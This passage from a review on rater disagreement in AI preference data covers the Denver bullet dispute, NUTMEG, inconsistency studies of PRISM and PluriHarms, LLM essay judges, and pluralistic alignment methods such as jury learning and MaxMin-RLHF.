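Hammond and Leonard Adelman used a similar separation in a real dispute, which they described in 1976. Dhami and Mumpower recount the case. In 1974 the Denver police department wanted to replace its round-nosed handgun bullets, arguing that they often failed to stop a person from firing back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet that flattens on impact. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected, and opponents said that such bullets caused worse injuries and were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets.

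Public hearings followed, and both sides brought in ballistics experts. Everyone argued for or against particular bullets, which mixed the question of what a police bullet should accomplish with the question of what each bullet does. Hammond and Adelman thought that officials were judging ballistics without being qualified to, while the experts were making policy and doing it poorly.

They first worked out which qualities mattered from the policy makers' point of view. There were three: how well a bullet stops a person from returning fire, how likely it is to cause serious injury, and how likely it is to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each quality without having to say which bullet the city should buy. Finally, Hammond and Adelman combined the two kinds of judgment in a weighted sum:

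$$S(y) = \sum_k w_k\, f_k(y)$$

where $f_k(y)$ is the experts' rating of bullet $y$ on quality $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight that the policy gives to that quality. The bullets in this table are invented, and higher ratings are better in every column.

| Bullet | Stopping a person | Avoiding serious injury | Safety of bystanders | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 50 | 50 | 46.7 |
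| Q | 90 | 20 | 20 | 43.3 |
| R | 70 | 60 | 60 | 63.3 |

R beats P on every quality, so any positive weights favor R over P. The choice between Q and R depends on values, because Q scores higher than R only if stopping a person gets more than two-thirds of the total weight. Two officials who accept all the ratings and still choose different bullets must therefore disagree about the weights.

In Denver, equal weights led to a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one, was less likely to cause injury, and posed less threat to bystanders. The police and the city council accepted it, and the department put it into use. The result was impressive, but Denver was an easy test of equal weighting as a way to settle conflicts of values. The chosen bullet, like R compared with P, was better than the old one in all three respects, so people with very different priorities could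 agree to the change.

Equal weights were also not fully neutral. According to Dhami and Mumpower, the experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly confounded. If bullets rated well on one were also rated well on the other, equal weights counted nearly the same consideration twice.

Adelman later concluded from this and similar projects that policy makers should be responsible for value judgments and technical experts for factual ones. Ordinary preference labels don't allow this division. When B picks a clearly reasoned medical answer, that choice reflects both B's guess about whether the advice is right and B's view of how much clarity matters. A company following the Denver method would ask doctors whether each answer was right, test whether patients understood it, and ask the people entitled to set the weights how much correctness and clarity should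 each count.

### Can facts and values be separated?

Critics doubt that disputes over facts can be separated so clearly from disputes over values. In *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, Mazur (1981) imagines a science court, a panel that rules on disputed facts, hearing a claim that five gallons of apple juice a year is harmful. Showing that something has no effect is inherently difficult, so the panel has to decide how much evidence is enough, and a sensible answer depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. In Denver, an expert who called a bullet safe for bystanders faced the same problem.

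Douglas, a philosopher who rejects the ideal of value-free science, notes that people widely accept that values play a role in choosing research projects and limiting methods, especially with human subjects. The Denver experts likewise measured the three qualities that policy makers had decided were important, and a different list would have led them to different facts.

Values can also shape what people believe. *Cultural Cognition and Public Policy* (2006) argues that sound information alone will not end disputes over issues like gun control and the death penalty, because a lack of information isn't what causes them. This is a serious problem for the test that uses evidence about a cue. If a rater rejects the evidence because of a value, the researcher would see only a stubborn factual belief.

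Experts can partly answer the first objection by reporting probabilities and leaving the threshold to someone else. If a doctor says that an answer has a 70% chance of being sound, a company that requires 60% will accept it and one that requires 90% will reject it, which makes it clear that the companies differ in caution. This separates facts from values well enough to locate some disagreements, even if no procedure separates them completely. Values still affect the choice of what to measure and the doctor's own beliefs.

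### NUTMEG and one true label per group

Developers usually have only existing labels and can't run new tests on the raters. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model for this situation, designed to remove careless labels while preserving disagreements between groups of raters. The model estimates a separate true label for each group, whereas older methods such as MACE estimate a single true label for each item and treat every departure from it as an error.

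The developer first says which group each rater belongs to. If rater $j$ belongs to group $k$, the probability that $j$ gives item $i$ the label $y$ is

$$P(y_{ij} = y) = \theta_j\,\mathbb{1}[T_{ik} = y] + (1 - \theta_j)\,\xi_j(y)$$

$T_{ik}$ is the group's true label for the item, and $\mathbb{1}[T_{ik} = y]$ is 1 if $y$ is that label and 0 otherwise. The rater's competence, $\theta_j$, is the probability of giving the group's label on purpose. The rest of the time the rater "spams", choosing labels at random with probabilities $\xi_j$. The model estimates $T_{ik}$, $\theta_j$ and $\xi_j$ together.

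For example, suppose there are two possible labels and a rater has a competence of 0.8. When spamming, this rater picks each label half the time, so the rater gives the group's label 90% of the time overall. If nothing else is known, one such rater's label is 90% likely to be the group's true label. If two such raters agree, their label is 98.8% likely to be the true one. If they disagree, each label is again 50% likely.

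Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. The data had 500 items with five labels each. They varied how often the groups truly disagreed and how often raters spammed. As real disagreement became more common, MACE, majority voting and three other methods got worse at recovering the minority's labels. NUTMEG recovered most of them and remained accurate for the majority. Its estimates of raters' competence correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, which can score a careful member of the minority as a careless rater.

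Accuracy was lower for the minority, largely because of missing data. With five raters drawn at random, about a third of the items would have no minority rater. In a second simulation, NUTMEG needed five labels per item to reach 92% accuracy on the labels of a group that made up 30% of the pool, and more than 15 for a group that made up 10%. NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement when the groups rarely disagreed, so it could estimate a small group difference in a pool that has none.

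On real data, the benefit depended on the task. Ivey and colleagues used ratings of politeness and offensiveness, grouping raters by gender, age, race or education. They trained classifiers on the labels each method produced and compared the predictions with the labels of new raters from the same groups. For politeness, NUTMEG's labels led to better predictions than the other methods' labels. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly, which Ivey and colleagues interpret as a sign that the disagreements did not correspond to the groups. For instance, some raters may find an encouraging remark offensive because it contains vulgar language.

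That result points to the model's main assumption, that everyone in a group would give the same label if they tried. Suppose a developer groups raters by age, and in every group 80% of raters are like A and 20% are like B. NUTMEG would tend to take A's choice as the true label in every group and count B's contrary choices as spam, however consistent B was. Ivey and colleagues suggest that groups based on raters' behavior could replace demographic ones, but they did not test this. Sorting raters by their labels would also make them look more unanimous on those labels than they really are.

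A separate true label for each group also does not show that the groups have different values. If older raters took "polite" to mean formal and younger raters took it to mean kind, NUTMEG could assign a remark two true labels even though the groups would have agreed if the question had been clearer.

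## What does the evidence say about values and noise in AI ratings?

Most datasets of AI ratings do not allow the tests described in the previous section. Raters usually see each item once, under one set of instructions, and nobody asks them afterwards what they had in mind. But some public datasets contain repeated or nearly repeated items, which show how much raters contradict themselves. Researchers can also check whether a rater differs from the group in the same way on many items. A recurring difference is not noise, although it could come from something other than values.

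### Ratings without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether raters have preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. The idea comes from survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse found that respondents' answers to the same political questions correlated only weakly from one survey to the next, which suggested that many had no opinion to report.

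Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, where people score answers from AI systems, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. The other dataset, from *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful 150 prompts are. There, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

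In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt, the answer and the AI model were all identical. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four categories:

| Category | Meaning | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | A standard greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
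| Measurement artifact | The score reflects a problem with the task, such as inattention | An answer that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, which may not be settled yet | An answer agreeing with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

The greeting was "Hi there! How can I help you today?", in reply to "Hello". A preference is unlikely to explain why one person would rate it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

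Both headline rates should be treated with caution. A robustness check in the same paper uses the same similarity threshold for PRISM but includes 43,933 pairs, of which 55% are inconsistent. The two counts are hard to reconcile, and the 55% rate fits the paper's other figures better than the 20% rate. PRISM pairs differ by 23.7 points on average. If only 20% of them differed by 15 points or more, that 20% would have to differ by at least 59 points on average, but the 44 identical pairs differ by an average of 35.

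The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from just seven pairs of prompts. In four of these, which supply 392 of the 673, one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other, so a careful rater should have scored them differently. In the other three, both prompts made the same request in different words. On those, a rater's two scores differed by 15 points or less in 71% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%.

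Even some of that 17% may not be noise. One of the three pairs consisted of two wordings of a question about how to run a nuclear reactor unsafely. Raters gave one version an average of 80 and the other 65. Erratic scoring alone would leave the averages about equal, as they were for the other two pairs. Many raters probably reacted the same way to the wording, since one version mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximizing power output.

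### How much disagreement is noise?

The sample included these 44 cases because their scores differed, so they do not show how often raters contradict themselves. Forty-four contradictions would be a high rate if raters had scored 50 items twice, but a low one if they had scored 5,000 items twice.

The categories also depend on the researchers' judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues classified a case as a non-attitude largely because they could see no plausible basis for a preference, so all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, unsurprisingly ended up there. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same. PRISM's raters also scored answers within conversations, and the same greeting may seem worse after a frustrating exchange.

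Instability within raters does not by itself reveal how much of the disagreement between raters is noise. That requires comparing two gaps on the same items:

$$\text{share due to inconsistency} = \frac{D_{\text{same}}^2}{D_{\text{different}}^2}$$

$D_{\text{same}}$ is the root-mean-square gap between two scores from the same rater, and $D_{\text{different}}$ is the root-mean-square gap between scores from two raters. The formula works because inconsistency contributes to both gaps, while any lasting difference between the raters contributes only to $D_{\text{different}}$. If the gap within raters is 20 points, inconsistency accounts for 44% of the disagreement when the gap between raters is 30 points and 91% when it is 21 points.

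*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) reports both self-agreement and agreement between raters for a different task, in which people labeled techniques of social influence in text. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, raters agreed with their own earlier labels at 0.44 and with one another at 0.32 to 0.33. If these figures are treated loosely as shares of variance, about 32% of the variation was common to all the raters, 12% was a stable difference between them, and 56% changed from one round to the next. Inconsistency would then explain about four-fifths of the disagreement. But the raters were learning the task between rounds, so some of the changes probably reflect learning rather than inconsistency.

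Raters also withdraw some of their own labels when they can review them. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people labeled how one sentence relates to another and explained each label. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after they reviewed their own work, and to 0.69 after they reviewed one another's. Some disagreement remained, as items still had an average of 1.50 different labels after the first review and 1.28 after the second. Peer review may have removed some defensible minority readings along with the mistakes.

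*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of how consistently people choose between AI answers. Ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices the second time. Choices they had first marked "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on choices marked "much better". Ordinary preference data often includes both kinds of choice and gives them equal weight.

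None of these studies estimates each rater's cue weights. A brief search found no study of AI preference data that both estimates these weights and has raters judge the same items twice. We therefore do not know whether raters like A and B would show the same cue weights a week later, or how much of their disagreement would remain if each were perfectly consistent.

### Does removing inconsistent raters help?

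Ghafouri and colleagues also tested what happens to majority verdicts when the least consistent raters are left out. Since no one had rated a PluriHarms prompt twice, they used an indirect measure. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in a random set of that rater's scores}}$$

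A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Most raters' average ratios were below 1, and the raters did not divide into a consistent group and an erratic one.

The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm than the less consistent half. The researchers also simulated five-rater panels, which judged a prompt harmful if most members scored it above 50. The paper's abstract says that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of the verdicts, but in the appendix, using only the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. The abstract's figure seems to be the sum of these two results, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

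The ratio may also measure something other than inconsistency. Suppose a rater scores the five prompts in a theme 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, from least to most dangerous, and spreads scores just as widely elsewhere. That rater's ratio is about 1, even though every score may be deliberate. A rater who gives 100 to everything in the theme has a ratio of zero. Strict raters can look consistent partly because scores near the top of the scale have little room to vary.

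Removing the raters with high ratios could therefore remove people who are more permissive or who make finer distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the 13-point difference as evidence that inconsistency biases the verdicts, but it could equally reflect different opinions about harm, which the filter would remove. They leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

### Differences that recur

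A rater whose scores were pure noise would be no easier to predict after 100 ratings than before. Li and colleagues tested this with PluriHarms. They gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts as examples and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. The average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 points when the examples showed the group's average ratings instead. Using the person's own ratings reduced the error by 23%, which means that much of what distinguishes one rater from another carries over to new prompts.

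Some of this gain must come from leniency. When Raj corrected for raters' use of the scale in PRISM, leniency alone accounted for a 7% reduction in error. The gain on PluriHarms is larger, but the data and methods differ too much to attribute the rest to judgment policies.

Li and colleagues also tried value profiles, a method from *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025). A value profile describes in ordinary language the values that matter for a rater's judgments. People could write their own, but here GPT-4.1 wrote each profile from the person's 100 ratings. Predictions based on the profiles had an average error of 23.3 points, lower than with the group's ratings but higher than with the person's own. A profile written this way summarizes how someone rated, which does not establish that they hold the values it describes.

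Stable differences also appear outside AI ratings. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) had people rate 30 scenarios for emotion and measured how each person's ratings departed from other people's. Departures in one half of a person's scenarios correlated at 0.66 with departures in the other half. Shuffling the raters' identities brought the correlation to about zero. Personal habits in using the rating scales might account for part of the 0.66 correlation.

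These differences can decide which AI system ranks first. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated the emojis that AI systems had chosen for sentences. In an analysis that left out the systems, 29% of the variance came from raters' overall leniency and 23% from their differing reactions to particular sentences. The choice of system accounted for only 0.7% of the total variation. Claude 3 Haiku ranked first, fourth or last depending on which of the three raters was left out.

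### Thresholds for hate speech

Two people can notice the same cues and still set different thresholds. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for this in HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts. Three people had labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. In the test set, 950 posts had conflicting labels. In 405 of these (42.6%), the raters disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or offensive.

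That is a moderate concentration, since an even spread across the three possible pairs of conflicting labels would put about a third of the disputes on each. Raters disagreed about 68% of offensive posts, 51% of hateful posts and 36% of normal ones. But "offensive" lies between the other two labels, so random wavering would also make it the most disputed.

The words that raters highlighted to justify their labels are better evidence. Muhumuza and colleagues measured overlap as the number of words both raters marked, divided by the number that either marked. On posts where raters were split between "hateful" and "offensive", the average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label. Some pairs marked exactly the same words and still disagreed, so they had evidently read the post and relied on the same part of it.

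This makes careless reading a less likely explanation but does not show that the thresholds are stable. A single rater whose threshold shifts from day to day would produce the same pattern. Muhumuza and colleagues say that three raters per post are too few to separate thresholds from noise. The dataset might allow a better test, because 106 of its raters labeled at least 50 training posts each. A researcher could check whether raters who were strict on one half of their posts were also strict on the other half.

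The researchers did train a classifier with a separate output for each of these 106 people. It was right on 54.5% of the disputed posts, compared with 57.9% for a classifier trained on majority labels. However, they averaged the separate outputs before measuring accuracy, which pools the raters again, so the result doesn't help much in deciding whether individual thresholds are real.

### What raters' backgrounds explain

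In PluriHarms, demographics help very little to predict disagreement between raters. We would expect them to help more if disagreement came mainly from values that people share with others like them. Li and colleagues recorded each rater's age, gender, race, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and experience of abuse online. They also gave the raters questionnaires on values, moral judgment and empathy. Together, these traits explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%.

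Raters with more experience of online abuse or heavier social media use gave higher harm ratings. Raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. Raters' traits also slightly affected how much weight they gave each cue. For example, the weight they gave to harm to children varied with their race or ethnicity, sexual orientation and political affiliation. An $R^2$ of 2.3% means the typical prediction error falls by only about 1%, and an $R^2$ of 6.9% means it falls by 3.5%.

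Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation lies between prompts, where traits cannot explain it. Even so, the 2.3% may overstate how much traits explain. Their analysis of traits adjusted for differences between prompts but not for the correlation among each person's 150 scores. With 100 raters, ten irrelevant traits would explain about 10% of the variance in the raters' averages by chance. If those averages make up a fifth of the total variance, chance alone would produce an $R^2$ of 2%.

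PluriHarms covers only English-speaking raters in the United States, and its sample of 100 is too small to be conclusive. Grouping raters by demographics also gave mixed results in tests of NUTMEG. People's values may differ strongly even if demographic effects are weak. In PluriHarms, people's own ratings were informative even though their backgrounds were not.

The influence of background may depend on whether raters have it in mind. In an experiment reported in *Activating the Annotator* (2026), some raters did an exercise that drew out their own experience before rating items for harm. Each person rated 10 of 30 items. The average rating was 3.12 out of 5 with the exercise and 2.78 without it. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had done the exercise would have the higher average about 62% of the time. The exercise may have helped people see harms they would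 otherwise have missed, but *Activating the Annotator* acknowledges that it may instead have led them to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

### Twelve AI raters of essays

AI raters can easily score the same item many times, so their inconsistency is much simpler to measure, but their lasting differences are harder to interpret. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, three times each. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 essays in English.

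On the Brazilian essays, the models' scores had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with human scores, so by this measure the models were about equally accurate, but they differed widely in severity. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B scored essays 30 points higher than the human reference on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. This 219-point spread doesn't show up in the correlations, because adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. On the English essays, the spread between models was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by at most 1%.

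The repeated scores allow the same division of variance as in the previous section:

| Part | Share of variance | What it measures here |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 60.2% | Differences between essays, including their topics |
| Rater | 16.7% | Severity |
| Rater by item | 15.3% | Differing reactions to particular essays or topics |
| Occasion | 7.8% | Changes when the same model scores an essay again |

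Even the occasion part, the variation between repeated scores, came largely from the temperature setting. Sunkavalli ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, which makes their output partly random, and this caused between 38% and 100% of that variation, depending on the model. Repeating a score made it more stable but not as accurate as a human rater's.

Sunkavalli did not test a score averaged across the models, but the published figures allow an estimate. The variances imply that two models' scores, each averaged over three attempts, correlate at about 0.77. The models' correlation with the human scores is well below that, partly because the human scores contain errors. Averaging all 12 models would raise the correlation with the human scores from about 0.52 to about 0.58. The average would still be 88 points below the human reference, because 11 of the 12 models scored more severely.

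Correcting each model's severity works better. When the correction was estimated from 100 essays with human scores, the typical error fell from 191 points to 160. With a pass mark of 600, the share of essays that Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed fell from 56% to 10%, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%. A correction for severity cannot remove differences between models that vary from essay to essay.

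These differences can change with the model version or the wording of the prompt, so it would be a mistake to read them as human values. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, and moving from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125, with no change in what people consider a good essay. Rewording the English instructions also changed which models were the most severe, though rewording the Portuguese ones had little effect. Weller and Barkett similarly found that describing a court's priorities in the prompt could substantially change a model's cue weights.

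AI raters can vary even more in less structured tasks. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) rated each interview in a set using 880 combinations of model, wording and format. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in scores, while stable differences between interviewees explained only 10.5%. Pooling AI raters can still recover useful information that is very hard to detect in a single rating. Averages over 330 of the combinations explained 53% of the variance in the interviewees' own answers to a depression questionnaire.

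### Nine AI raters and one labor market index

Whether disagreement between AI raters matters depends on what researchers do with the ratings. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) used nine models from Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai to measure how exposed British jobs are to generative AI. For 44 tasks in each of 25 groups of occupations, the models estimated how likely it was that AI could reduce the time needed by at least a quarter. The researchers then weighted each task by how important workers said it was in their own jobs.

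The nine models ranked jobs similarly by exposure, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. But the share of jobs with exposure scores above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% with one model to 38% with another.

Henseke and colleagues also measured how well a single set of ratings reproduced the ranking of tasks when they changed one thing at a time:

| What changed | Consistency of the ranking |
|---|---|
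| Random seed, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 |
| Random seed, GPT-4o | 0.891 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.845 |
| Model version, within OpenAI | 0.841 |
| Company | 0.756 |
| Model version, within Google | 0.745 |

Ratings changed little when the same model repeated them, so most of the disagreement between models was not random. Two versions of Google's model differed about as much as models from different companies did. A panel with one model from each company could therefore miss much of the variation.

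The researchers ran each later analysis nine times, once with each model's ratings. In the first analysis, the pay gap between more and less exposed occupations was about 2% narrower after 2022, with estimates ranging from 1.8% to 2.2% across the nine models. Disagreement between models accounted for less than 5% of the pooled estimate's variance. The gap was already narrowing before ChatGPT's release, so this result does not show that AI was the cause.

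In the second analysis, which used all nine models' ratings, new job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations after 2022. When the researchers adjusted for how easily people can do each job from home, seven models' ratings gave a significant increase in exposed occupations and two gave a slight decrease. The pooled result was indistinguishable from zero, and disagreement between models contributed 98% of the variance. A researcher using only one model could have reported a clear increase or no effect, depending on the model.

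Exposure to AI and the ability to work from home correlate at 0.82 across occupations. Adjusting for the ability to work from home therefore removes much of what the models' ratings share and leaves mostly the part where they differ. Similarly, raters A and B agree less when the well-cited answers are no longer the clearly reasoned ones.

Averaging the nine models raised the reliability of the task ratings from 0.75 to 0.96, but that figure accounts only for errors that differ from model to model. If all nine models share a mistaken belief about what AI can do, averaging will not remove it, and the reliability calculation will treat it as part of the true ranking. The models may share such beliefs because they probably learned from many of the same texts, including discussions of which jobs AI would affect. As a partial check, Henseke and colleagues compared their index with an earlier one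 that exists in two versions, one rated by people and one by GPT-4. Their index correlated equally well with both, at about 0.76 and 0.75, which is some evidence against a bias found only in language models.

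## What do proposals for pluralistic alignment do with several policies?

A developer who has found that raters A and B follow different judgment policies still has to decide what the AI system should do when those policies conflict. Researchers working on pluralistic alignment, which aims to build AI that serves people with differing values, have proposed several rules for this. The rules differ in how much influence they give A and B, and in their effects if B's apparent policy is only inconsistency.

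### Three aims

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out three aims that later work still uses. "Overton pluralism", named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable, means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. "Distributional pluralism" means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. "Steerable pluralism" means adopting a specified perspective, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalization as a form of steerable pluralism.

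Suppose the two medical answers recommend different treatments, and that 80% of raters are like A and 20% are like B.

| Aim | What a patient would see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Both recommendations, one with its trials and the other with its argument | A weak answer may appear as good as a strong one |
| Distributional | The first recommendation 80% of the time, the second 20% | Someone must choose the population, and its common mistakes become common answers |
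| Steerable | The recommendation that fits the perspective the patient asked for | Someone must decide which perspectives to allow, and the system may turn them into stereotypes |

A patient's treatment should not depend on chance, so distributional pluralism fits poorly here. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it mainly for simulating populations and testing surveys. For advice, they suggest the Overton approach, perhaps with a statement of how much support each answer has. But if B is only an inconsistent version of A, the second recommendation may have no real supporters. A developer who counted labels would still find that 20% favored it and might call it a reasonable view.

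Weller and Barkett add that faithful steering means adopting the target policy, not just imitating its outputs. The difference is hard to see in ordinary medical answers, where a system steered toward A but still judging like B would usually give A's verdict anyway.

Matching a population's overall distribution can also hide errors. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another choose an option, and a system swaps the two figures. If the groups are equally large, the system matches the overall 50:50 split but is wrong about both groups. Their survey of the field contains 18 entries on distributional pluralism, 16 on steerable pluralism and only four on Overton pluralism. An early Overton system, Modular Pluralism, combined a general language model with models of particular communities and used another model to summarize their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement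 Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to write the range of views directly.

### Juries that state whose judgments count

Pooling gives a group of raters influence in proportion to the labels it happened to supply. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, an early alternative, proposed that the developer should choose those proportions openly. They built a classifier that decides whether an online comment is toxic:

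1. A model learns to predict how each individual rater would score any comment.
2. The developer fills the seats of a jury, usually 12, by specifying characteristics, such as six women and six men.
3. The system picks raters with those characteristics at random, predicts their scores and averages them.
4. It repeats this with 100 juries and returns the median of their averages.

The training data came from 17,280 people, who had scored 107,620 comments from 0 to 4. When predicting individual scores on new comments, a standard classifier was off by 0.90 points on average. A version of the jury model given only each rater's demographic groups was off by 0.81 points, and the full model, which was also given the rater's identity, was off by 0.61. Group membership therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement. The error for Black raters fell from 1.12 to 0.65 points.

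Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 content moderators to compose juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 usable juries, the share of non-White raters was 2.9 times their share in the original data. The juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments, typically the more divisive ones. But the two systems also used different prediction models, so some of these differences may not be due to the juries' makeup. Testing a jury with the same makeup as the dataset would have separated the two effects.

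The jury's choice between the two medical answers depends on how many jurors judge like A or like B, and on how the jury combines their judgments. A scores the answers 9 and 3, while B scores them 4 and 8. If a jury of 12 averages its scores, the first answer wins with five or more jurors like A. If each juror votes for one answer and the majority wins, it needs at least seven.

A jury is fairly tolerant of inconsistency. If B has A's policy but makes random slips, the model should learn B's usual judgment, so the votes predicted for B would mostly match A's. This requires enough labels from each rater to tell slips from a policy, and most raters in the study had scored only about 20 comments.

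Someone has to choose the jury, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could pick racist jurors or blame the jury for the company's own decisions. They reply that pooling also has a jury, which nobody chose deliberately and which was 74% White in their data. They want organizations to publish their juries so that people can challenge them. Publication would make the choice visible but would not give the people affected any power to change it.

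### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed a rule that needs no choice of proportions. Their method sorts raters into groups with a mixture of reward models, then trains one language model to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_{\pi}\left[\min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_u(y)] - \lambda D(\pi)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ gives the probability of each answer the language model might write, $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$, and $\lambda D(\pi)$ penalizes drift from the starting model. Each round of training adjusts the language model to raise the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest average.

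If the system always gave the first medical answer, A would get 9 and B only 4. If it always gave the second, A would get 3 and B 8. Giving each answer half the time gives both raters an average of 6, which is the best possible result under max-min with these two answers, ignoring the penalty. A third answer that both raters scored 7 would do better under max-min. The result is the same whether B's group makes up half of the raters or 1%.

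Chakraborty and colleagues prove that training on a single pooled reward leaves a gap between what a group gets and what it would get from a model trained for that group alone. Their lower bound on the gap increases as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive. They call this an impossibility result. Max-min training also produces a single language model, so if A and B want different things, it can share the loss between them but cannot remove it.

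The researchers tested the method with users simulated by GPT-4. When one group outnumbered the other 10 to 1, a pooled reward model ranked only 42% of the smaller group's pairs correctly, compared with 70% when the groups were equal. They then trained language models and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the starting model's. Averaged over three tests, the smaller group preferred the new answers 45% of the time after pooled training on the 10:1 mix and 57% after max-min training. The larger group preferred them 55% and 57% of the time, respectively.

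However, the max-min reward models seem to have learned from equal groups, so the fairer comparison is pooled training on equal groups, which gave 53% for the group that was smaller in the 10:1 mix and 55% for the other. Each test used only 50 prompts, so an advantage of 2 to 4 points could easily be chance.

*MPO* (2025) later related max-min to training on a weighted sum of the groups' rewards. Max-min amounts to using the weights that make the best achievable total as low as possible. In the medical example, these weights are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so both answers total 6.

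The main objection is that max-min can give a small or noisy group a veto. Suppose B's labels are random, so that B's reward model scores every answer at about 0. Then no answer can raise the minimum above about 0. Once A's average reaches that level, training no longer rewards better answers for A.

Another problem is that max-min compares scores across reward models, although only the differences between scores from the same model have meaning. If all of B's scores were 100 points lower, B would always look worst off, and max-min would train the system for B alone. A developer has to put the groups' scores on a common scale first, and the labels cannot determine that scale.

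Defenders can reply that the rule is meant to protect small groups from the majority, and that a developer should verify that a group is real before giving it this power. Wu and Bodhwani recommend resampling, prediction on new items, and checking whether an inferred group adds anything to simpler descriptions of the raters. These checks would probably exclude a group made up of random labels, but they would not stop a real group of 1% from blocking an answer that scores 5 for them and 10 for everyone else, in favor of one that scores 6 for all.

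Max-min has one advantage over rules that weight groups equally. Wu and Bodhwani point out that under equal weighting, splitting one perspective into two increases its influence. If a developer divided A's group into two identical halves, A's view would get two-thirds of the weight instead of half. The result under max-min would stay the same, because the split wouldn't change the lowest reward.

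### Several rewards from anonymous labels

Juries and max-min training both require records of who gave each label. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues tried to find several reward functions without such records in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024). They treated each label as a test, which a reward function passes if it ranks the pair as the rater did. In the usual sense, a reward function is Pareto-optimal if no other passes all the same tests and at least one more.

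The method starts with a random collection of candidate functions and shuffles the labels. It keeps the candidates that match the first label, then the survivors that match the second, and continues until one candidate remains or the labels run out. If no survivor matches a label, the method skips that label. When A and B labeled the same pair in opposite ways, which candidates survive therefore depends on whose label comes first. The method repeats the selection with new shuffles, makes small random changes to the winners and starts again.

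In a simulated maze, some users wanted an agent to take the top door and others the bottom one. The method produced agents that suited both groups, while the comparison method suited only one. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels, the method's set of rewards scored the unsafe answer higher on 17.6% of adversarial prompts, compared with 25.1% for a pooled reward model, but was 2.1 points less accurate on helpfulness. Scoring answers by a low percentile of the set reduced the unsafe share to 15.0%. Distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of scores, had already reached 13.4% with slightly better helpfulness.

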